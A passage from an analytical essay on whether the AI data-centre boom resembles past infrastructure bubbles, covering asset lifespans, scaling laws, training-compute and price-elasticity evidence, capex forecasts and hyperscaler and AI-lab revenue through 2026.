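Odlyzko himself is unimpressed by comparisons between AI and the railways. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calls such analogies "useful but dangerous". People remember the manias that ended badly, but the paper cites research finding that average returns are not necessarily lower after an industry's share prices rise sharply, even though a crash becomes more likely.

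Companies were using their accelerators, whereas much of the fibre went unused. Thompson quotes Andy Jassy saying in 2025 that Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it, and Amy Hood saying that Microsoft had been short of space and power rather than chips. But the railways also carried traffic, and their shareholders still lost large sums.

People had to wait for the telecoms bust to get cheap capacity, but they have been able to use AI services since 2022, some of them free. If investors are paying for part of that use, accelerators can benefit the public even if they wear out before any bust.

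The hyperscalers also began with large profits from other businesses, while many fibre companies had little except their networks and debts. Mark Zuckerberg has said he would rather Meta "misspend a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence, and Meta's shareholders could absorb much of such a loss. This ability to absorb losses makes a financial crisis less likely, but it also weakens the productive-bubble argument. Fibre became cheap because its builders went bankrupt. A solvent hyperscaler can keep spare capacity for its own products or leave a site half-finished instead of selling cheaply to newcomers. Bargains are more likely to come from neoclouds and developers that borrowed to build.

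### What would outlast a bust

Fibre that carriers laid in 1999 was still useful ten years later, but few accelerators would be. The table shows how much working life each asset has left after standing idle. It assumes that fibre lasts 25 years, the length of the contracts under which carriers sold undersea capacity. As before, it assumes that data-centre buildings and power supply last 20 years and computing equipment five. The last column combines the data-centre figures, weighted by cost, with computing equipment making up about two-thirds of the total.

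| Years idle | Fibre | Buildings and power | Computing equipment | Whole data centre, by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| 3 | 88% | 85% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 0% | 24% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 16% |

A short slump would therefore leave the public with a useful surplus, but if demand took as long to arrive as it did for fibre, little more than the buildings and power would be left. These numbers depend on how long chips last, but even at twice the assumed life, the chips would be worn out after ten years. Odlyzko noted that the telecoms boom's optical equipment and routers also became obsolete, while the fibre in the ground did not.

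The most durable parts of an AI data centre are the land, the grid connection, the substation and the shell of the building. These also take the longest to obtain, so a later owner would save years as well as money. Cooling and electrical equipment inside the halls may need replacing sooner, because each generation of chips uses more power per rack. A remote site built for training would have fewer other uses than one near a city.

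Thompson puts most of his hope in assets outside the data centre, especially new power stations and chip factories. Power infrastructure is the more versatile, since a power station or transmission line can serve any customer it can reach. Solar and nuclear plants are cheap to run, so if bankruptcy wiped out their construction cost, their electricity could be very cheap for decades. That gain depends on how much new generating capacity the boom pays for, and a data centre that only takes power from existing stations adds none.

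The ideas that come out of a bubble last even longer. Thompson draws on *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who argue that a bubble gets many people to work on related problems at once, each trusting that the others will supply the missing pieces. His example is from 1999, when Microsoft, competing with Netscape, added a feature to its browser that let web pages fetch new data without reloading. The feature made it possible to run serious software in a browser, and eventually weakened Microsoft's hold on the PC. In AI the equivalents would be new chip designs and cheaper ways to train and run models. These could outlast every accelerator bought in the early period, although it is hard to know how many of them researchers would have found with less money.

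## The forecasts behind the spending and how they fared

A planner who approved an AI data centre in 2023 was guessing how much computing the company could use in 2025 or 2026. The guess rested on four assumptions:

1. Each generation of models would need far more computing to train than the one before.
2. The larger models would be good enough to justify their cost.
3. As AI became more efficient, use would grow even faster, so the total amount of computing would still rise.
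4. The customers who were ordering capacity in 2023 were a reasonable guide to later demand.

Executives seldom put numbers on these forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg did in July 2024, when he said that Llama 4 would probably take almost ten times as much computing to train as Llama 3.

### Scaling laws

Planners thought in multiples of ten because of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and its errors. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020, and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised them in 2022. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In DeepMind's version,

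loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because language is partly unpredictable. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best balance between the two, ten times the computing cuts the loss above E by about 30%, and a hundred times cuts it by about half.

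Each further improvement of the same proportion therefore takes ten times as much computing as the last. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A planner who extended that trend over a two-year lead time would have expected the largest training runs to be 25 times as large when the data centre opened.

Scaling laws are weaker support for the assumption that larger models would be worth having. Customers pay for the work a model can do, and the laws do not predict which tasks become possible at a given loss, the measure of a model's prediction error. Developers had seen earlier models learn to write code and pass exams as the loss fell, and they expected larger models to gain more abilities in the same way.

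Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, expresses this expectation mathematically. In the model, the share of work tasks that AI can automate rises with the computing used to train and run it, and better algorithms count as extra computing. Epoch AI lists the model's simplifications, which include leaving out the supply and quality of data and assuming a fixed set of tasks. A planner who reasoned this way in 2023 relied on the same simplifications.

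### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each large model, and its figures provide a check on Zuckerberg's forecast.

| Model | Training operations (× 10^25) | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
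| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, preliminary) | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama 4 | about 38 | almost 10 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 46 | 12 |

Behemoth used about 1.4 times as much computing as the largest Llama 3 model. The models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, used far less. Together they took 7.38 million GPU hours (one chip working for one hour is one GPU hour), according to the model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. The Llama 3.1 family took 39.3 million. Interconnects' *Llama 4* attributes the reduction to a design that uses only part of the model for each fragment of text.

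Meta said at the launch that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. But Interconnects judged that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outclassed it, and described independent test results for the released models as ranging from medium to bad. By July the research firm SemiAnalysis was calling Behemoth an "epic fail".

Meta had enough chips to train Behemoth in a much larger run. It had spoken of training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs, but it used about 32,000 for Behemoth. xAI's Grok 3, released two months before Llama 4, shows that a run of the size Zuckerberg forecast was already possible.

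The forecast also explains less of Meta's spending than it seems to. In August 2024 Goldman put Meta's reported total at 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. If all of them were as fast as the chips that trained Llama, they could have supplied the GPU-hours used to train Scout and Maverick in about half a day, and ten times those used for the whole Llama 3.1 family in about four weeks. A training run needs chips wired together in one place, so the forecast mattered for the size of Meta's largest cluster. Most of the GPUs must have been for other work, such as experiments, ranking posts and answering users.

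That is probably why a disappointing model did not leave Meta with a large surplus. The company responded by spending more. SemiAnalysis found that Meta was putting up GPU clusters in tents in mid-2025 to save construction time. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from a new laboratory.

### Better models with smaller training runs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it was widely considered a disappointment. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly better, but it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

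The change came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when developers train it on particular skills. Developers had typically used 100 times as much computing in the first stage as in post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to teach models to reason at length in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut first-stage computing about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, first-stage spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million.

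By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had been trained with less than three times as much computation as GPT-4. Fivefold growth each year would have brought that to 56 times as much. The largest training runs stayed closer to this trend, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 24 times as much computation as GPT-4, but the models trained with the most computation were not always the best.

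Planners who expected much better models were right, although the improvement came largely from methods that did not exist when they ordered the first data centres. Their expectation about training holds up better if training is taken to include research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. Spending rose because the new methods needed many experiments. Reasoning models also moved some of the demand from training to inference, because they produce longer answers.

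### If AI gets cheaper, do people spend less on it?

Cheaper AI could have left the data centres short of work. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing, today's customers need only a tenth of the chips, unless they ask for many more answers. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number ε:

new use = old use × (old price / new price)^ε

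If the price falls tenfold and the elasticity, ε, is 1.3, use rises by a factor of 10^1.3, or about twenty. Customers buy twenty times as many answers at a tenth of the price, so total spending doubles. If ε is 0.7, use rises only about fivefold and spending halves. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, at which spending stays the same.

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold fall | Spending after a thousandfold fall |
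|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 0.5 times | 0.13 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2 times | 8 times |

Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal because the price of AI has fallen so far. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models as good as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper.

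The reason for a price cut also affects how many chips the extra use requires. If the price per answer falls to a tenth and use rises twentyfold, revenue doubles. If the cut comes from better software that lets each chip produce ten times as many answers, the supplier needs twice as many chips. If the supplier is giving up its profit margin instead, each answer takes as much computing as before, so it needs twenty times as many chips.

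Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity using prices on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Different suppliers often run the same open model and change their prices from day to day. When one supplier cut its price by 1%, its sales rose by slightly more than 1%. Some of those sales came from other suppliers of the same model, so the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower, and Demirer and colleagues saw limited scope for cheaper AI to increase total spending. (Two of the four worked at Microsoft and one partly at Amazon, so the result did their employers' case no favours.)

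But a study of daily prices cannot account for a product that takes a developer six months to build and makes sense only at the lower price. Nobody had a long-run estimate to plan with in 2023, and there is still no good one.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that models process and suppliers charge for.) This comparison is even less useful to a planner, because the more expensive models are usually better, so the result mostly shows that developers care about quality.

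Despite the thousandfold price cut, the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in Demirer and colleagues' data, because customers kept moving to better models. Spending therefore rises about as fast as the number of tokens. The formula leaves out better products, which contributed at least as much to the growth as lower prices did.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 challenged the builders' assumptions about training and efficiency. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the cost of using DeepSeek's models at about a tenth of the going rate. On 27 January 2025, investors who expected AI labs to need fewer chips sold Nvidia's shares, which fell 17%. The fall took almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value, the largest one-day loss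 any company had suffered.

Satya Nadella replied on social media that the "Jevons paradox" had struck again. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was put to many new uses. In the formula, Nadella was betting on an elasticity above 1. On Amazon's earnings call in February, Andy Jassy said he had never seen cheaper technology lead to less total spending on technology.

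The companies then spent more in 2025 than they had planned, rather than making the cuts that some investors had expected DeepSeek to cause. Eight days after the fall in chip shares, Alphabet forecast that it would spend $75 billion that year, and it spent $91 billion. Amazon forecast over $100 billion and spent $132 billion. Meta had announced $60 billion to $65 billion a few days before the fall and spent $72 billion.

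*Photons = Tokens* treats the growth in use after DeepSeek's price cut as a direct example of the Jevons paradox. The evidence for this is thin. The companies had committed to much of their 2025 spending before January, they were watching one another, and reasoning models were increasing the computing needed for each answer regardless of price.

Most customers also stayed with the more expensive closed models. Open models such as DeepSeek's cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues, but they never reached 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's best models still cost $25 to $30 per million tokens of output, against less than $0.20 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Usage by customers who stayed with expensive models is not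 evidence of how much more people use when the price falls tenfold.

### Forecasts of capital spending

Financial analysts forecast the hyperscalers' capex every year, so their forecasts are easy to check against actual spending. Goldman Sachs noted in December 2025 that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 had implied growth of about 20%. *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put the late January 2026 consensus for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple at $383 billion for 2025 and almost $500 billion for 2026, a rise of about 30%.

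| Year | Growth in capex that analysts expected in January or earlier | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | 51% |
| 2025 | about 20% | 69% |
| 2026 | about 30% | 75% to 105% (company guidance in October) |

The groups of companies differ slightly, and the range for 2026 depends on whether the 2025 figure includes leases, but the direction is the same each year. *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) reports that estimates for 2026 had passed $600 billion by the end of April. By October, the guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone totalled at least $720 billion.

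Some of the increase reflected higher component prices rather than extra capacity, so even an analyst who correctly predicted the number of servers would have underestimated capex. Meta raised its 2026 forecast by $10 billion in April, mainly because components had become more expensive, and Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion to the same cause.

More importantly, companies decide their own capex. Analysts who underestimated it misjudged how much executives were willing to spend, which is separate from customer demand. A better test of demand is analysts' forecast of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 revenue from AI cloud services, which Otto reports rose from $18.8 billion in January 2025 to $23.6 billion a year later. By that measure, analysts had also underestimated demand by about a quarter, although the later figure was still a forecast.

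### "We have continued to underestimate"

The companies say they too underestimated their computing needs. In an earnings call transcript that Meta (2026) published in April, chief financial officer Susan Li answered an analyst's question about 2027 spending by saying that "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs" even while adding capacity quickly. She said this was because AI had kept advancing, Meta's teams kept finding new projects, and employees had begun to use AI heavily in their own work. Meta was renting capacity from other cloud companies to catch up, and such deals and equipment orders had added $107 billion to its contractual commitments in one quarter.

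Gerut reported that Microsoft expected to stay short of capacity through 2026. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described demand from inside and outside the company as unprecedented.

These statements count against the idea that the companies forecast well. A company that follows the newsvendor rule and builds to the 80th percentile of an accurate forecast runs short only one year in five. If each year were independent, the chance of running short three years in a row would be 0.2³, or less than 1%. The years are not independent, since one surprise can upset several years of plans. Late deliveries of chips and power also caused part of the shortage. Still, repeated shortages suggest that the companies' forecasts were too low, or that they had built a much smaller safety margin than their executives implied in speeches.

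Meta's shortage is also weaker evidence of demand than Microsoft's, because its teams do not pay for computing as an outside customer would, and people can nearly always find a use for something that costs them little. On the same call, an analyst asked Zuckerberg which signs would show that the investment was earning a healthy return. He called it "a very technical question" and said he watched the quality of the models and products first, then their growth, then the money. He added that Meta did not have a very precise plan for how each product would grow. If Meta turned out to have built too much, Li's fallback was to bring capacity into use more slowly or cut later spending.

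### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd had published his expectations in March 2025, and in August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel that collects numerical forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). He scored his predictions alongside the panel's and those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

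| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the time it takes a person | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
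| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but Todd's forecasts were still too low on both tests. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

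The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

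Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow part of the way back to its old rate. He also misread low test scores. Scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be close to rapid gains.

Not every forecast was too low. Most of the panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given.

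Another set of forecasters did better. Epoch AI scored a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025 and found that the median answers were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. On a cybersecurity test, they were 20 points too low. Todd's claim that "almost everyone" was too slow therefore depends somewhat on whose forecasts he counted, though these forecasters also guessed too low when they missed.

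Todd's forecasts date from 2025, after the companies had made their first large commitments, so they cannot show what planners knew in 2023. But they show that independent experts were still expecting too little in 2025, which makes it harder to call the companies reckless merely for expecting more than the experts did.

### A good forecast or a lucky one?

A planner can forecast total demand correctly for the wrong reasons. Suppose that in 2024 a company expects to need 100 units of capacity in 2026, 60 for training very large models and 40 for answering users. It actually needs 20 for training and 90 for users. The total of 110 is close to the forecast, but the company predicted three times the training capacity it needed and less than half the capacity for users. With slightly different errors, it would have had a large surplus.

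Something like this may have happened with coding agents, programs that plan a software task, write and run the code, and correct their own mistakes. According to *State of AI*, programming's share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. *Memory Scarcity* reports that requests from agents overtook those from people around February 2026, and that each agent request used about fifteen times as many tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Prices fell over the same months, but the paper's statistical tests could not establish whether lower prices caused the growth.

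OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so programming makes up a smaller share of AI use elsewhere. Even so, the customers of 2023 were a poor guide to what AI would later be used for, although their orders correctly indicated that demand would grow.

When executives defended the spending in mid-2024, they did not describe agents that work alone for hours. Zuckerberg talked about an AI assistant, better advertising and training Llama 4. Microsoft pointed to its office assistants and to customers building on Azure. It had been selling a coding assistant since 2022, so it knew that programmers would pay for AI, but that product mainly suggested the next few lines as a person typed. An agent that works alone for hours needs far more computing, and models became reliable enough for such work only after the early period. Todd's March 2025 article, one of the clearer predictions, called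 agents the next stage of scaling, but it came at the end of that period.

The AI builders had about a year of demand figures on which to base a forecast, along with scaling laws that concerned the quality of models rather than the number of customers. Amy Hood had argued in 2024 that Microsoft did not need to know which applications would grow. That is a reasonable defence, since an electricity company can forecast total demand without knowing which appliances people will buy, but it does so from decades of figures. American telecoms carriers had also built general-purpose capacity on a confident forecast of total demand, which was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

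Some of the evidence needed to tell skill from luck has begun to appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers devote to research, training and inference. Similar estimates for each year since 2023 would show what the early data centres were used for. A long-run estimate of price elasticity that holds model quality constant would show whether efficiency increased demand for chips, or reduced it while better products made up for the loss.

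The most direct evidence of whether the companies foresaw today's demand or were lucky would be the capacity plans their boards approved in 2023 and 2024, which the hyperscalers have not published. If a plan showed that a company saw a realistic chance of demand as high as today's and expected most of it to come from inference, that would be good evidence of foresight, even if the plan never mentioned coding. Reserving most of the space for a training run ten times the size of the last one would suggest luck.

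## Whether the demand arrived

By late 2026 far more people and companies were using AI than when the hyperscalers placed their first large orders, but some of that use brought in little or no revenue. Free users add to a data centre's costs, and a company that reports using AI in a survey may spend only $50 a month on it. Revenue is better evidence of demand, especially when it comes from customers who could easily stop paying.

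### Users and business surveys

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users across all OpenAI products in September 2026. The number of users therefore doubled about every eight months for two years, then grew by half in the third year. Google's Gemini app reached 1 billion users in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

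Most of OpenAI's weekly users pay nothing. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users at the start of December 2026, which is about one in twelve of OpenAI's weekly users. At $20 a month, the original price of a ChatGPT subscription, paying users would bring in $24 billion a year. Advertising to everyone else was generating revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, about 6% of OpenAI's total.

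Surveys give very different figures for how many businesses use AI because they put different questions to different companies. The US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* found that 3.7% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 9% in mid-2025. The figure was about 18% by the end of 2025, but the bureau had by then widened the question to cover any business function. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* put adoption at 88%, up from 55% in 2023. The Census Bureau counts every business equally, whatever its size, while McKinsey's respondents lean towards large companies. McKinsey also counted a company as using AI if it reported regular use in just one part of the business.

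About 45% of the customers of Ramp, which issues company payment cards, were paying for AI products in late 2025. Ramp's customers are probably younger and more technical than the average American business, but the figure is at least based on their actual payments.

The cloud companies' own usage figures are hard to interpret. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that more than 2,000 businesses had used over 100 billion tokens in the past year, and that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion. At $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $1 million, a modest software bill for a large company. Token counts can also grow much faster than spending. Amazon (2026) reported that tokens processed on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had risen nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on it. Millward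 (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that Microsoft's number of Copilot customers paying by use grew more than 75% in a quarter, but it is hard to judge how large that increase was without the starting number.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly to the people and companies that use AI, so their revenue is a closer measure of demand. Both usually quote a run rate, which is revenue over a recent period scaled up to a full year. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for the years to 2025 come from statements by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The last row is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or 1.7 times OpenAI's.

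| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| End of 2024 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| End of 2025 | over 20 | about 9 | about 30 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 40 | about 68 | about 108 |

By the end of 2024, the five hyperscalers had spent $376 billion on capital expenditure in two years, while the two leading labs had annualised revenue of $7 billion. Sceptics at the time were right that this revenue was tiny, but hardly any of them expected it to grow about 15-fold in less than two years, as it then did.

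### Growth at the three clouds

The next table compares the third quarter of each year, using the companies' published results. Microsoft first reported Azure's quarterly revenue in October 2026, at $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The combined totals for earlier years therefore include an estimate for Azure, worked back from its published growth rates.

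| Third quarter | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | Combined revenue ($ billion) | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 27% | 35% | 38% | 37 | – |
| 2023 | 12% | 29% | 22% | 44 | 18% |
| 2024 | 19% | 33% | 35% | 55 | 26% |
| 2025 | 20% | 40% | 34% | 71 | 29% |
| 2026 | 39% | 48% | 103% | 110 | 56% |

Cloud revenue growth slowed sharply in the year after ChatGPT's release, when many customers were cutting cloud bills that had grown during the pandemic. Growth recovered in 2024, but only to rates the industry had seen before. In late 2024, cloud revenue showed a healthy business but little sign of a boom.

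In 2026, AWS grew at its fastest quarterly rate in nearly five years, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion. Alphabet's shares still fell almost 13% the day after it reported, but the analysts quoted by Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, blamed slower growth in search and the cost of the build-out, and none complained about cloud demand.

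Some of this growth came from hardware sales rather than from greater use of Google's own data centres. Google has begun selling complete TPU systems, and these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Selling a system brings in revenue once, while renting out the same chips brings it in every month. Cloud revenue also includes ordinary storage and computing. Customers who run AI in the cloud tend to buy more of these too, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), so the companies cannot cleanly separate AI's contribution.

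### Contracts for future capacity

Backlog has grown faster than revenue. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) collected the figures for the third quarter of 2025. For 2026, AWS's figure comes from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of Amazon's October earnings call. Microsoft's 2026 figure comes from its *FY27 Q1*, and Google Cloud's comes from Pichai's July remarks.

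| Backlog ($ billion) | Third quarter of 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 200 | 578 (September) |
| Microsoft, all business customers | 392 | 677 (September) |
| Google Cloud | 155 | 514 (June) |
| Total | 747 | 1,769 |

The total backlog has more than doubled in about a year. Oracle, which is not in the table, had already more than tripled its backlog to $455 billion by September 2025. Customers were committing to larger amounts, further ahead. In late 2025, AWS's backlog was worth about a year and a half of revenue at the rate it was then earning, and a year later it was worth just over three years.

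The backlog demonstrates demand, but it is little evidence of demand for the data centres of 2023 and 2024, because most of it is for computing capacity that does not exist yet. It also depends on customers being able to pay, and a few AI labs account for much of it. Pichai said existing Google Cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%, which suggests that ordinary customers are not overcommitting.

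### When the revenue came

The table below compares the three cloud companies' spending with the revenue that followed, in billions of dollars. The middle column is the rise in their combined quarterly cloud revenue from a year earlier, multiplied by four.

| | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft | Added cloud revenue, yearly rate | OpenAI and Anthropic, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 113 | 27 | 2 |
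| 2024 | 180 | 45 | 7 |
| 2025 | 288 | 63 | about 30 |
| 2026 | about 590 (guidance) | 157 | about 108 |

The two revenue columns overlap, because the labs pay much of what they earn to the cloud companies. Capex began growing rapidly in 2024, and cloud revenue did so in 2026. Construction time explains much of this two-year gap, because Amazon pays for capacity six to 24 months before it can bill customers for it.

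The hyperscalers seem to have waited very little for paying customers once a site was ready. Throughout 2024 and 2025, they said they were renting out AI capacity as fast as they could open it. But the AI labs paid them largely with investors' money, so how far the early orders ran ahead of paid use depends on whether one counts payments from the labs or from the labs' own customers.

The people who use AI took much longer to pay enough. David Cahn's estimate of the revenue needed for the chips of 2023, spread over five years, comes to $40 billion a year from those users. OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025 and, by Benjamin Todd's count, $100 billion a year in July 2026. If their revenue grew steadily in between, it passed $40 billion a year in about February 2026, roughly two and a half years after a typical 2023 order. Counting other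 companies' AI products would make that date earlier. Microsoft alone put its AI revenue at $13 billion a year in January 2025, although some of that probably came from OpenAI. Two years is a reasonable lower estimate of the delay.

Paying for the chips bought in 2024 required another $90 billion to $120 billion a year in AI sales, depending on whether the estimate starts from the companies' capex or from Cahn's own figure. That brings the requirement for both years' chips to between $130 billion and $160 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026 the two labs' sales had reached $108 billion, and adding everyone else's AI sales probably brought the total close to the requirement.

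But this test is generous, because it credits all of 2026's revenue to the oldest data centres. The same customers also have to pay for the capacity added in 2025. Cahn's estimates up to June 2025 imply that everything bought by then needed $328 billion a year in revenue, and the two labs were earning about a third of that. Demand on the scale that the early orders needed did arrive, roughly two years late by the generous test, but by then the companies had built far more.

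### How short was capacity?

The hyperscalers have reported shortages every year since 2023. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained". In October, Microsoft's Amy Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes Andy Jassy as saying that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "Customers are gobbling it up".

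All three have reason to report a shortage. It justifies their capital spending to shareholders and encourages customers to sign long contracts before someone else takes the space. The statements could be true and still be weak evidence of demand, because whether there is a shortage depends on the price.

Suppose a supplier has 150 units of capacity. At a price of $10, customers want 100 units, and the elasticity of demand is 1.3. At $5 they want

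100 × (10 / 5)^1.3 ≈ 246 units

and the supplier can truthfully report that demand exceeds supply by 64%. At $7.30 customers would want exactly 150 units and there would be no shortage. For a free product the effect is more extreme. In March 2025 OpenAI had to limit the use of a popular image generator, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that its GPUs were "melting". Many of those users would have vanished if OpenAI had charged them the cost of each picture.

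A shortage can also come from late supply. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, which Hood attributed to delays in capacity from outside suppliers. Some of the excess demand she described on the same call must have been customers waiting for space that Microsoft had expected to have by then. S&P Global named power as the main constraint on the cloud companies in a March 2026 article. If a company plans for 100 units, receives 80 and sells them all, demand could have been only 80 without anyone noticing that the forecast was too high.

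There are several outside checks, but none is conclusive. CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2025* found that only 1.6% of the space in the main American markets was vacant, a record low, and that tenants had already taken nearly three-quarters of the space under construction. Empty halls would have raised the vacancy rate, but hyperscalers and neoclouds are the biggest tenants, so the figure partly measures the confidence of the companies making the bet.

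Profit margins are better evidence on price. If a cloud company were filling its data centres by charging too little, its margin would probably fall as AI became a larger part of the business. Instead, Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and AWS's rose from about 35% to 39%. Customers were therefore paying well above the running costs, although the margins depend on how many years the companies expect their chips to last and leave out the cost of capacity still under construction.

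Open-market rental prices for accelerators should also rise in a real shortage, and buyers have no reason to exaggerate those prices.

Together, the checks support the companies' claim that the capacity was in use and that customers paid a profitable price for it. They reveal much less about demand from final users. An AI lab can rent chips at full price and resell their output at a loss. The cloud company then sees a shortage of capacity, but the lab's investors are subsidising the demand behind it.

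### Do customers earn a return?

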